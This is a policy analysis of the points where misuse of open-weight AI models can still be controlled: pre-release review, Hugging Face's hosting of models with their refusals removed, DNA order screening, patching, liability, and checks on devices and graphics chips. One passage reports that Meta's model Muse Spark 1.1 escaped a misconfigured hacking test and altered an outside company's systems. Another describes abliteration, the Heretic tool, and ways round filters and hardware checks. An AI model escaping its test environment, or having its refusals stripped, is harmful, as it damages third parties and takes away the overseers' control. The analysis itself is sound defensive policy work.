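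Some of the remedies in Anthropic's proposal require the developer to restrict a model after release, which it cannot do once others have downloaded the weights. Review before publication therefore makes the most difference for open-weight models, provided that the reviewer examines what they can do with their refusals removed.

In the United States, by contrast, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement, according to Lawfare. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, wrote in August that the programme apparently excludes open-weight models. He attributes this partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association against the separate idea of restricting Chinese open models through export controls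 and other measures. The government has kept the programme's terms secret, so it is hard to establish how firm the exclusion is.

MacCarthy uses Meta as an example. Its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got out of a misconfigured hacking test and altered an outside company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason why this should exempt it from the same tests. He concedes that people can strip the safeguards from open models but argues that they can also defeat those of closed ones, for example through fine-tuning. This comparison understates the risk of open weights, because a provider can detect and stop misuse of its own fine-tuning service. But his argument doesn't depend on the comparison, because a review can measure a model's capabilities whether or not its safeguards last.

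MacCarthy accepts that a review would also need some power to stop a model that fails. The usual objection, which he quotes from the AI reporter Tony Peng, is that an American ban would stop only law-abiding companies and researchers while others downloaded the weights abroad. MacCarthy wants to make compliance a condition of selling any model in the United States and to seek an agreement with China. That matters because many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Z.ai used its own judgement when it held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of testing, and no American rule appears to have required it to wait.

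## Hugging Face and the control points that remain

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, most people get them from Hugging Face. The company can delete any file on its site, so it is the next party after the developer that can slow a model's spread. On 3 September 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) writes that more than 18 million people use the site to share over 3 million models, and promises that the site will stay open to every model builder.

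### Altered models on the site

Hugging Face held more than 6,500 models labelled "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" in July, according to Stokel-Walker's (2026) *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, published in November by the news site Transformer. All three labels mean that someone has removed the model's refusals. Abliteration disables a small part of the model's internal machinery that, as researchers discovered in 2024, largely determines whether it refuses. This makes the model much less likely to refuse. Heretic is a free program that automates the process. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported a similar count of over 6,000 abliterated models at the end of May, up from about 600 in 2024.

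Altered models therefore make up about 0.2% of the site, and not all of them are dangerous. The same model can appear several times in different quantized formats, and an uncensored model with a billion parameters can't do much. But the count misses altered models that their uploaders didn't label. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, describes a way to find these. The method links each model to the datasets it was trained on, then uses a few known cases to classify the rest. For example, a model trained on a dataset with the refusals removed is probably uncensored. Hugging Face could use the same method to search its own site.

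Hugging Face's rules don't clearly cover models whose refusals have been removed. *Hugging Face Content Policy*, from the terms-tracking service ConductAtlas, quotes a ban on content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices". Removing a model's refusals may lead it to write malware on request, but this doesn't prove that anyone designed it for that purpose. The policy is stricter about child sexual exploitation material and pro-terror material. According to ConductAtlas, uploaders must take steps beforehand to minimise the risk that their files could generate either.

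In early October Hugging Face removed a copy of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. The same uploader still offered another altered GLM-5.3, which supposedly refused only 7.5% of harmful requests, so the main difference may have been the name. But a third altered GLM-5.3, from someone else, stayed online even though, according to its description, it was built for offensive hacking and had written working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model and left the others.

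Hugging Face had given a partial answer on a related subject in July 2025. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* quoted its head of communications, who said that staff were always working to identify content that broke the rules and asked people to report any they found. She did not say whether the company searched for such content itself. Hugging Face's *Moderation* page explains that reporting a model opens a public discussion and alerts the uploader. In July 2026, a European watchdog found that seven of nine leading image tools on the site would undress a woman on request, according to Stan (2026) in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*.

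The *Hugging Face* guide from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, notes that a security company automatically scans models on the site for viruses and similar code. These scans protect the person who downloads a model but not anyone that person might harm.

### What deleting a model achieves

The cybersecurity expert Alan Woodward told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but offering ready-made copies to everyone was a different matter. A ready-made copy saves more work when the model is large. According to NPR, Heretic needs two lines of instructions and can finish in minutes, and the head of an AI security company said a $400 laptop was enough. Altering GLM-5.3 cost Anthropic about $4,400 and required expertise.

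Deleting uncensored copies from Hugging Face restricts the use of large models more than small ones that run locally, because anyone who can run an 8-billion-parameter model can download the ordinary version and alter it at home. To prevent that, Hugging Face would have to delete the ordinary version too, which would also block its legitimate uses. A narrower rule would work better, removing or restricting altered copies only when testing shows that the base model has serious hacking ability. Most small models would be unaffected, and moderators would not have to guess an uploader's intentions.

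Deleted files also reappear elsewhere. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models of real people under pressure from its payment processors. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that users had organised on Discord to save the models and had uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. The developer of Heretic told NPR he was making sure people could still get his program if sites started removing abliterated models. Alibaba runs ModelScope, a large Chinese alternative to Hugging Face, and people can share weights directly through BitTorrent.

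### The other links before misuse

The developer's decision to publish is the first control point and the only one that can keep a model off home computers entirely. Each company makes that decision by its own standards. CFG compares two cases from 2025. Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek published the weights of an R1 update that scored higher on general benchmarks. CFG acknowledges that general benchmarks are a poor measure of that risk, but the example shows that one company's caution does little to restrain another. CFG proposes sorting models into tiers and allowing a developer to publish one only after showing that it is safe enough for its tier. In 2026, restraint was still voluntary, as when Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks.

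The programs that run models come later in the chain. Gomes names two popular ones, Ollama and LM Studio, which let people run quantized models on ordinary computers. Neither is designed to check what a model is for, and Ollama's own library has long offered an uncensored version of Llama 2. A government could require such programs to reject known uncensored models, but Ollama's source code is public, so anyone could delete the check. Changing a few weights would also give a model file a new fingerprint, so a blocklist would miss it.

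Apple and Google have more power over phones because they approve the apps in their stores. Google Play requires apps that generate content with AI to let users report offensive output from inside the app. That helps when someone gets an offensive answer by accident, but people who chose an uncensored model to get such answers have no reason to report them. Android users can also install apps from outside the store, and desktop users don't need an app store. A check built into the operating system would be harder to avoid, though Apple abandoned its plan to scan photos on iPhones.

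Governments can also restrict sales of high-memory chips, though this does not affect chips people already own. American export controls are the main example, and Gomes cites both their effect and their limits. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 data-centre chips in about eight months. Controls on gaming cards have done less to keep models off home computers. The RTX 5090 version that Nvidia introduced for China in August 2025 has 24 GB of memory instead of 32 GB, but Qwen3.8 27B needs only 15 GB at 4 bits.

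Cloud companies have some control over people who rent computing to alter or run a model too big for their own machine. They can end a customer's contract, and their terms forbid attacks on other people's systems. Removing a model's refusals doesn't break that rule, and to the cloud company the job looks much like a business training a model on its own documents. A stricter rule could require customers who retrain the most capable open models to identify themselves. It would cover people altering GLM-5.3 but not those altering a small model on a laptop.

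### Liability for developers and distributors

Courts can order compensation after harm occurs, and the prospect of paying it may make companies more careful. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) explicitly treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Injured people can claim compensation from the maker of a defective product without proving negligence. Someone who substantially modifies a product and puts it on the market counts as its maker, so Gomes lists the directive as a control on companies that offer altered models.

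The directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. Its preamble says that putting such software on an open repository doesn't count as placing it on the market. A hobbyist who uploads an uncensored model for free would probably be exempt, and so might Hugging Face for hosting it. A company that builds the same model into a paid product can be liable for defects in the whole product. Courts will have to decide the cases in between, such as a company that gives its weights away to attract customers to its paid service. They will also have to decide whether weights count as open-source software when the licence forbids certain uses or the developer keeps the training data secret.

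Victims of misuse would also find it hard to claim under the directive. Only individuals can claim, so a company that lost money in a break-in could not. Claimants must also show that the product was defective, which is hard when an uncensored model did what its user asked. The directive seems better suited to a medical chatbot that gives a patient dangerous advice than to a criminal's hacking assistant.

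Under another EU law, the Digital Services Act, a hosting site is not liable for illegal material its users store there unless it knows about the material and fails to act. A detailed report from a user can therefore put pressure on Hugging Face to remove an illegal file, but publishing an uncensored text model is generally legal. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields websites from most liability for what users post, but it is unclear how far that protection extends to model files. The rules may change. A White House AI task force has made recommendations on liability for cyberattacks, according to a November 2026 summary on Newsroom America.

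Liability works best against companies that have money and a reputation to lose. It has little effect on anonymous uploaders, and Gomes notes that it does not address non-commercial misuse. Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face might make liability slightly more useful there, since a rich owner has more to lose in court.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A language model can help someone plan a biological weapon, but that person still needs physical material. One source is a company that makes DNA to order from a genetic sequence the customer submits. Suppliers can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who is buying. This control works even if the customer planned everything offline.

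On 5 November 2026 the White House turned what had been voluntary screening into a condition of federal research funding. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, explains the rules:

- Researchers with federal life-science money must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA), verify customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.
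- Benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in a customer's own laboratory, must refuse jobs that an approved screening program has not authorised.
- Violations can cost a researcher their funding at once and bar them from federal money for up to five years.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works. Its largest gap is that it doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening and can take business from suppliers that screen. NTI wants Congress to merge two pending bills and extend the rules to every supplier. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter supporting mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis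 Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) summarises other weaknesses that biosecurity experts described to *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries that an attacker could avoid screening by splitting an order among suppliers into pieces below the length limit, though he still thinks the policy will make misuse harder. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the policy covers benchtop machines only if they are new, and that people can modify pathogens without making DNA from scratch. The US standards agency NIST must write the standards and test the screening programs, but the policy doesn't guarantee it enough money.

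AI can also help people get past the screening, because biological design tools can change a protein's sequence while keeping its function. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes a possible response from Google DeepMind, a hidden watermark in AI-designed proteins that suppliers could look for. The watermark only identifies designs from tools that apply it, and an attacker with a local design tool would use one that doesn't, so a missing watermark would be little evidence that a protein wasn't designed with AI.

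Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, has set goals for 2030 that show how much remains to be done (Monrad et al., 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). It wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also wants to keep enough information secret that an attacker can't easily tell which suppliers would let an order through.

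### Accounts and payments

People who commit fraud or spread propaganda need accounts on other companies' services, and those companies can close the accounts no matter which model wrote the messages. Platforms quickly closed the accounts behind the Chinese campaign against Sanae Takaichi, and the campaign's posts got almost no engagement. This is good evidence that closing accounts can work, although one case doesn't show how often it does. Closing accounts works less well against a scammer who emails one victim at a time and can open a new account for free.

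Payment companies can act against both criminals and the websites that serve them. Civitai changed its rules because it needed card payments, which suggests that payment companies can get results when public complaints do not. But they have no such power over people who give models away, and criminals can ask to be paid in cryptocurrency. Payment companies also answer to their shareholders, and they can cut off lawful businesses without a court or a public rule deciding what is acceptable.

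### Patching as a defence

Fixing a software flaw stops every attack that depends on it, whether the attacker used a local AI model, a closed one or none. In 2025 the American cybersecurity agency CISA set deadlines, usually of a few weeks, for federal civilian agencies to fix flaws that attackers were already exploiting. Private companies mostly set their own deadlines.

Users remain exposed until they install a published fix, because attackers can work backwards from it to the flaw, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox. Suppose a constant fraction of the remaining users install the fix each day, so that half have it after H days, and attackers have an exploit after t days. The average time a machine is exposed is then

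exposure in days = (H ÷ ln 2) × 2^(−t/H)

| Half of users have the fix after | Attackers have an exploit after | Average exposure per machine |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 2 days | 41 days |
| 30 days | 9 days | 35 days |
| 7 days | 2 days | 8 days |

In this example, delaying attackers by a week through a later model release cuts exposure by 15%, while getting half of users to update within a week instead of a month cuts it by 80%. The calculation leaves out machines that nobody ever updates, which attackers can exploit for years.

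No patch can exist for a flaw that only the attacker knows about, and hospitals and factories can't always stop a machine to update it. Defenders have to protect machines they can't patch by separating them from the rest of the network and watching for intruders.

### Which controls still work against an offline user

Neither the developer nor Hugging Face can intervene when a user has the weights and runs them offline. To do harm, though, the user usually has to contact a victim, buy something or move money. The table ranks the control points by how effective they remain against such a user.

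| Control point | Who can act | Rule or practice in 2025–26 | Main way round it | Effect on an offline user who has the file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software patching | Software makers and their customers | CISA deadlines for federal agencies | Unknown flaws, machines nobody updates | Full, for flaws with a fix |
| DNA orders | DNA suppliers | US policy of November 2026 | Private funding, split orders, older machines | Strong once the user orders DNA |
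| Platform accounts | Social networks, email services | Removal of fake accounts | New accounts | Moderate once the user goes online |
| Payments | Banks, payment companies | Pressure on Civitai | Cryptocurrency, free services | Moderate if the user wants money |
| Liability | Courts, victims | EU directive, from 9 December 2026 | Anonymity, free-software exemption | Weak, and only after harm |
| Rented computing | Cloud companies | Terms that forbid attacks | Models small enough for a home computer | None, unless the user needs a bigger model |
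| Programs, app stores and operating systems | Ollama, Apple, Google | Google Play's reporting rule | Open-source programs | None, unless the machine already contains a check |
| Chip sales | Governments, chip makers | US export controls | Smuggling, cards already sold | None, unless the user needs new hardware |
| Hosting sites | Hugging Face | Content policy | Mirrors, altering a model at home | None |
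| Release decision | The developer | Voluntary testing and delay | Another developer's model | None |

The order is almost the reverse of the chain from training to harm. The developer's decision comes last because the user already has this model, but it would come first for the next, more capable one. Patching and DNA screening have to work against whatever models are already out, and governments that rely on these defenses need to strengthen them before a dangerous ability reaches home computers.

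### One attack from start to finish

A common crime is to break into a company, lock its files and demand money to unlock them. In this example, 100 would-be attackers want an uncensored model to help with this. The percentages below are assumptions, chosen only to show how the controls combine.

| Step | Possible control | Share stopped | Attackers left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get an uncensored model | Hugging Face removes altered copies | 10% | 90 |
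| Run it at home | None | 0% | 90 |
| Break in through a known flaw | The company has installed the fix | 60% | 36 |
| Spread through the network | Staff notice the intruder | 40% | 22 |
| Force the company to pay | The company restores its files from backups | 50% | 11 |
| Collect the money | A cryptocurrency exchange freezes it | 25% | 8 |

Without any action by Hugging Face, nine attackers would succeed instead of eight. If 80% of companies had installed the fix instead of 60%, only four would succeed. The result for Hugging Face depends on the assumption that few attackers give up when the easiest download disappears, which is plausible because small models are easy to alter.

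In the example, each attacker makes one attempt, but a local model allows more at little extra expense. If each attacker could try ten companies, most would probably find at least one that had not updated. Companies that had installed the fix would still be safe from attempts that relied on that flaw. An attacker who contacts hundreds of companies also leaves more traces than one who contacts a single victim, which gives staff, police and payment companies more chances to notice a pattern.

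### Legitimate users, foreign hosts and defenders

Restrictions on uncensored models also affect people with good reasons to use them. NPR's examples are security researchers and police officers who simulate terrorist plots. Heretic's developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, says most of the demand comes from legitimate research (何, 2026, *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*). He has an obvious interest in saying so, and nobody can observe what people do with these models offline. Weidmann also told NPR that letting only the powerful have unrestricted models would "lock in power structures forever". Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits don't outweigh the risks. Andrew Arditi, one of the researchers who made the 2024 discovery behind abliteration, wants a middle way that lets people customise models without removing every safeguard.

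Restrictions on one site or in one country may send people elsewhere. A government could order internet providers to block a foreign host, but music pirates have long evaded such orders. DNA suppliers are easier to influence across borders because they must physically deliver their product and want American customers. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that American requirements could therefore lead foreign suppliers to screen orders without a treaty. Britain, the EU and New Zealand are working on their own rules. Model files are harder to control this way because they cross borders at almost no cost, and the people who share them often aren't selling anything.

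The most serious objection is that defenders need open models. After the July break-in, Hugging Face's staff used GLM-5.2 because closed models refused to help. It let them work through more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours, which would normally take days. *Hugging Face遭攻击取证受阻，只能靠国产GLM 5.2救场？* (华, 2026) reports that the company now advises others to have a vetted model ready on their own machines before an attack.

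There is no sign that the staff needed an altered copy, so removing uncensored versions from the site would probably not have stopped them. That could change if developers find ways to make refusals hard to remove. An open model that reliably refused to read attack code would be as useless to an investigator as the closed models were. The investigator would have to look for an uncensored copy or register in advance with a company that offers vetted access.

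## Apple's photo-scanning plan and checks on the device

Hugging Face can't control a file once someone has downloaded it, but the company that made the phone or computer might be able to. A check built into the device can work without an internet connection, wherever the user got the weights. The best-documented attempt to build one was for photos rather than AI. In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check the photos people stored in iCloud, its online storage service, for known images of child sexual abuse. It postponed the plan within a month and dropped it in December 2022.

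### How the photo check was meant to work

Online services commonly compare uploaded photos with lists of known abuse images on their own servers, where the service can see every photo. Apple moved the comparison to the phone so that it would learn nothing about people's ordinary pictures. Apple (2021) set out the design in a security review, and Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) gives a shorter account:

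1. Child-protection organisations turn each known image into a fingerprint, a short code computed from how the picture looks. A cropped, resized or black-and-white copy gets the same fingerprint. Apple called its fingerprinting program NeuralHash.
2. Apple keeps only fingerprints that at least two organisations under different governments have submitted independently. It encrypts the list and includes the same copy in the operating system of every phone.
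3. Before a photo goes to iCloud, the phone compares its fingerprint with the encrypted list. The cryptography hides the result even from the phone, which packs it into a "safety voucher" with a small copy of the photo and uploads both.
4. Each matching voucher holds one share of a secret key. Apple's servers can open the matching vouchers only when an account has enough shares, which Apple expected to mean 30 matches. Until then, they cannot even count the matches.
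5. Apple's staff look at the small copies. If these show abuse, Apple disables the account and reports it to the American clearing house for such cases.

The 30-match threshold was meant to protect people from accidental matches. In Apple's trial, NeuralHash wrongly matched 3 of 100 million ordinary photos, and Apple assumed a higher rate of one in a million to be safe. At that rate, someone with 5 million photos would have five false matches on average. If the errors were independent, the chance of 30 or more would be about 3 in 100 trillion, far below Apple's limit of one in a trillion.

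That calculation does not cover people who deliberately make a harmless picture match. Apple therefore added a second, different fingerprint check before the human review, as the blog Educated Guesswork explains. Anyone could avoid the system by switching off iCloud Photos, because the phone then computed no fingerprints.

### Why Apple dropped it

Researchers published attacks on NeuralHash within weeks of the announcement. More than 90 civil society groups urged Apple to abandon the plan, according to New America's *A Technical Explainer on Apple’s Concerning Privacy Changes*. In an August 2023 letter to the campaign group Heat Initiative, Apple said it had abandoned the plan because scanning everyone's private photos would create new openings for data thieves, and searching for one kind of content could lead to bulk surveillance.

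Fourteen security researchers had made much the same case in *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, October 2021). They argue that scanning on the device amounts to intercepting everyone's communications, because encryption protects little if software has already searched the message. Scanning on a server reaches only what people upload, but with a small change to its settings, a scanner on the phone could also search notes and photos that never leave it.

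Such a change is hard to detect because the list is secret. Nobody can publish a collection of abuse images, so users can't check whether the fingerprints include a photo of the Tiananmen protests. Apple's safeguard was a serious one. It required every image to be on the lists of two organisations under different governments, so no single government could add one. But this would not help if two governments cooperated, or if a law forced Apple to change the software itself.

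Abelson and colleagues cite Green Dam, a filter China required on all new PCs from 2009, as a precedent for scanning that goes beyond its stated purpose. Its makers advertised it as a pornography filter, but it also searched for terms such as "Falun Gong" and reported them to the authorities. Its bugs let any website the user visited take control of the PC. Green Dam shows that scanning can expand, though China's government may have wanted political censorship from the start. It is weaker evidence about what a democracy would do with a system like Apple's.

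### Scanning private messages in the EU

The EU has debated a similar idea since 2022, when the European Commission proposed a regulation on child sexual abuse that critics call Chat Control. The proposal covered end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read, so a service could have complied only by scanning messages on the device or weakening the encryption.

For now, services in the EU may scan unencrypted messages but don't have to. The earlier legal basis for scanning expired on 3 April 2026, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Joint Statement Calling for a Durable Legal Framework to Protect Children* (2026). In July, EU governments adopted a replacement that exempts end-to-end encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026).

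The permanent rules are still in dispute. Anoni.net's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) describes the positions in late November. The European Parliament wanted to allow searches only for known images, only of particular users, and only with prior approval. At least nine governments wanted to let services also search for new images and for grooming, in which an adult approaches a child to abuse them. Negotiators had provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted messages.

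That agreement is now in doubt. Ireland, which chairs the governments' side of the talks, has proposed deleting the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning, according to a leak described in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026). The German Bar Association warns that the change could allow scanning on the device. The talks are due to end on 8 December 2026.

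The regulation covers messaging and hosting services, so it would not apply to a conversation with a model on one's own laptop. But it will produce evidence relevant to any check on the device. *Chat Control 2* (Alexandersson, 2026) reports that, from 1 February 2027, companies that scan under the temporary rules must publish their numbers of hits and their error rates.

### What phones already check

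Apple kept another part of its 2021 announcement. On children's accounts, the Messages app uses a small image-recognition model to spot nude pictures, blurs them and warns the child. Apple learns nothing about it. Google's Messages app has a similar warning. On some phones, Google's software also listens to calls for signs of fraud, such as a caller who claims to work for a bank and demands an urgent transfer, and alerts the user.

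Phone makers also put filters around the AI models they build into their devices. Apple lets app developers use the language model in its operating systems, and the system checks both the prompt and the reply. Google has comparable filters for Gemini Nano, the model that Android apps use through a system service. For its downloadable Gemma models, Google publishes an optional screening model called ShieldGemma.

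The built-in filters cover only the company's own model. They do not check the output of an app that includes its own weights, such as a 4 GB copy of an uncensored 8-billion-parameter model. Apple or Google could require such apps to add a filter before accepting them into their stores, and that rule would reach most phone users.

Nudity and scam warnings work partly because the device's owner wants them. Abelson and colleagues distinguish antivirus software, which protects the user, from client-side scanning, which acts against the user. A fraudster would want to remove a filter that stops his own device from writing scam emails.

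### Why a conversation is harder to judge than a known image

NeuralHash checks only whether a photo is a copy of one on the list, regardless of who has it or why. No such list can exist for dangerous conversations, because each one is worded differently. A filter for conversations has to judge their subject and purpose, and a question about how much of a drug is fatal may come from a nurse, a novelist or a poisoner.

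A trained model can make such judgements, but it makes many more mistakes. Abelson and colleagues mention that Europol searches text for some 5,000 words connected with drugs and guns. Such a list on everyone's phone would flag hunters, gun collectors and writers.

Even a small error rate matters when dangerous requests are rare. Suppose that people send a billion prompts a day to local models, that one in ten million is dangerous, and that the filter wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless prompts:

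dangerous prompts = 1,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 100

false alarms ≈ 1,000,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000,000

Even if the filter catches every dangerous prompt, only about one alarm in 10,000 is real. At two minutes per alarm, checking them all would take more than 4,000 people working eight hours a day.

| Harmless prompts wrongly flagged | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real, at best |
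|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 1 million (Apple's assumption for photos) | 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10 million | 100 | 50% |

A threshold like Apple's works well when errors strike at random, but errors in judging text don't. If 100 million people each send ten prompts a day and a million of those prompts are wrongly flagged at random, only about 12 innocent people a day would have three or more flagged. But the same million false alarms could come from 100,000 toxicologists, security researchers and crime writers whose every prompt looks suspicious, and a threshold would protect none of them.

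Screening a smaller, riskier group would produce fewer false alarms. If 1% of prompts went to uncensored models and included all the dangerous ones, a filter on those models alone would raise 10,000 false alarms, and about 1% of its alarms would be real. However, people who use uncensored models are the least likely to leave a filter running.

The Canadian Centre for Child Protection answers such arguments by saying that every detection method makes mistakes, including speed cameras and airport scanners, and that society handles those mistakes with sensible procedures. It adds that PhotoDNA, Microsoft's program for matching known images, never produced the flood of false alarms that critics predicted. This is a good defence of matching known images, but it hardly applies to judging new material, for which more than 500 scientists expected unacceptably high error rates, according to Breyer's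 *‘Danger to Democracy’*.

A filter can also block a prompt without reporting the user. A false alarm then blocks one harmless prompt, and nobody has to review it. But an attacker can keep testing new wordings offline, without penalty, until one gets through. Reporting would make those attempts risky, but it would also send a million innocent prompts a day to human reviewers.

### Checks in the graphics card or its driver

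A check on the hardware would apply whichever program the user runs. The forum post *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?* proposes that Nvidia's cards load only models with a safety certificate. The check could go into CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on its cards. The post compares these certificates to the ones websites use to prove that they encrypt traffic, and suggests requiring them only for dangerously capable models so that hobbyists could keep altering weaker ones.

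Nobody can yet certify a model as safe, so one proposal is to certify instead that the file is the developer's unaltered original. That would block uncensored copies, but also a version that a clinic had trained on its own documents. It would not stop an original that is dangerous as published, as GLM-5.3 may be.

The website comparison also fails because the graphics card's owner may not want the check. A browser inspects a website's certificate to protect the visitor, but an owner who loads an uncensored model would prefer no inspection. The card processes a model only as a series of multiplications, and an owner could avoid detection by changing the format of the weights or loading them in pieces. A card that refused all unfamiliar computation could not run new games.

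In 2021 Nvidia limited the speed at which some of its gaming cards could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, to keep them available for gamers. This was easier than restricting language models, because mining is a much more recognisable computation. But Nvidia accidentally removed the limit in a test version of its driver software within weeks. Miners also had money at stake, as criminals would, and by May 2022 the mining company NiceHash had software that restored full speed.

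A commenter on the forum post suggests building the check into the chip, as Apple does. iPhones run only software that Apple has approved, and the commenter says nobody has published a way around this on recent models. Some Nvidia chips have related security features, but the commenter says these have probably had little testing.

Even a perfect check would apply only to new products. An owner can keep an old driver and an old card, or use no graphics card. An ordinary PC with 90 GB/s of memory bandwidth could run a 4-bit, 8-billion-parameter model at up to about 22 tokens a second, which is enough for most of the campaigns Puri simulated.

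### The case for rules in data-centre chips

Gomes argues that because users can strip safeguards from a model's weights, safeguards should be built into the computers that run it. He draws on a proposal called FlexHEG, which would enclose an AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a small processor that checks whether the chip is being used according to agreed rules. The system could be used to prove, for example, that a training run stayed below a certain size without revealing the data.

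He suggests starting with three rules:

- Chips keep a signed record of every training run above a set amount of computation.
- The most capable models run only as registered copies, which nobody can secretly duplicate.
- Chips check in periodically with a licensing authority, and lose some of their abilities if they fail to.

For machines without an internet connection, Gomes proposes licences that the chip can verify by itself and that expire unless renewed. He accepts that older chips would stay outside the system for years, and compares this to leaded petrol, which new rules phased out gradually.

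The comparison is less reassuring for gaming cards, because an old card becomes more capable as models improve. An RTX 5090 bought in January 2025 could run Qwen3.8 27B nineteen months later, and will run the models that replace it.

Gomes is mainly concerned with data-centre chips, and his rules suit them better than consumer hardware. They would help track people who train large models or run many copies of them. Like the EU's rule on modified models, they would miss someone altering an 8-billion-parameter model at home. A 27-billion-parameter model would not count among the most capable. Extending the rules to every gaming PC would mean licensing a consumer product that people mostly use for games, much as proposed print-blocking rules would require 3D printers to block gun parts.

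### Who would be covered

On-device checks depend on who controls the machine. The table assumes that makers or governments decided to apply them to downloaded models.

| Machine | Who decides what runs on it | Possible check | Main way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone | Apple | App rules and the operating system | Use another device |
| Android phone | Google and the phone maker, partly the owner | App rules and the operating system | Install an app from outside the store |
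| Windows PC or Mac | Mostly the owner | Operating system or driver | Keep an old version, or install Linux |
| Linux PC with a gaming card | The owner | Driver or card | Old driver or card, or the main processor |
| Rented server | The cloud company | Certified chips and contract terms | Another provider |

The checks are strongest on phones, which run the weakest models. Most machines that can hold a model of around 30 billion parameters are PCs, where the owner can replace the operating system, so a determined attacker would use a PC.

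Safeguards on ordinary users' locked phones are still worthwhile, because some harm comes from people who make little effort. A teenager who wants a fake nude of a classmate may give up if the phone's app store offers no program that makes one. Filters on built-in models and rules for apps could prevent much of this without scanning anyone's files. They would do much less against fraud, hacking and biological weapons, where a few persistent people do most of the damage.

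### Privacy, repression and the replies

A prompt to a local model is often more private than a message, since no other person receives it. Someone might ask about an illness, a debt or how to leave a violent husband. Abelson and colleagues warn that a scanner on a phone could help an abusive partner who has access to the phone, and that criminals or foreign governments could exploit bugs in the scanner. They also note that people already harass journalists by sending them abuse images and then reporting the journalists. Someone could do the same to the user of a local AI assistant by emailing them text that sets off the scanner when the assistant summarises it.

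An authoritarian government could use a compulsory filter on AI prompts to block questions about banned religions or opposition politicians as easily as questions about nerve agents. Local models are useful in such countries because the authorities cannot see what people ask them.

Defenders of device checks can reply that a filter could block requests without reporting them to outsiders, just as Apple's nudity warning reports to nobody outside the family. This answers most of the surveillance objection but not the censorship one, because the government or company still decides what people may ask their own computers. Limiting the filter to a short public list of subjects, such as making biological weapons, would help, but keeping the list short would depend on politics.

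Child-protection groups argue that privacy is not the only right at stake. The Internet Watch Foundation and its co-signatories warned that without a legal basis for scanning, children would suffer "from day one". The argument is persuasive for known abuse images, because matching finds evidence of a real crime with few errors. A dangerous prompt is much weaker evidence of a crime, since most people who ask how a poison works never poison anyone.

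Courts could instead authorise searches of particular suspects, as the European Parliament wants for messages. Police in some countries install surveillance software on a suspect's phone with a warrant, and such software can read prompts to a local model along with everything else. This approach works only when investigators already suspect someone, so it would not catch a careful person who works alone and offline. It would help with fraudsters and hackers whose victims have reported them.

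## Printable gun files and music piracy as precedents

Governments and record companies tried to stop people from sharing files long before model weights became a concern. Local models are like printable gun files in that they can help someone commit a violent crime, and like pirated music in how quickly and widely copies spread.

### The Liberator pistol

In May 2013 Cody Wilson, a law student in Texas, published the files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol that anyone with a 3D printer could make. Within days the US State Department told his group, Defense Distributed, to take them down, because putting them online might count as exporting weapons data without a licence. The group complied, but by then people had downloaded the files more than 100,000 times, and copies stayed up on The Pirate Bay and other sites.

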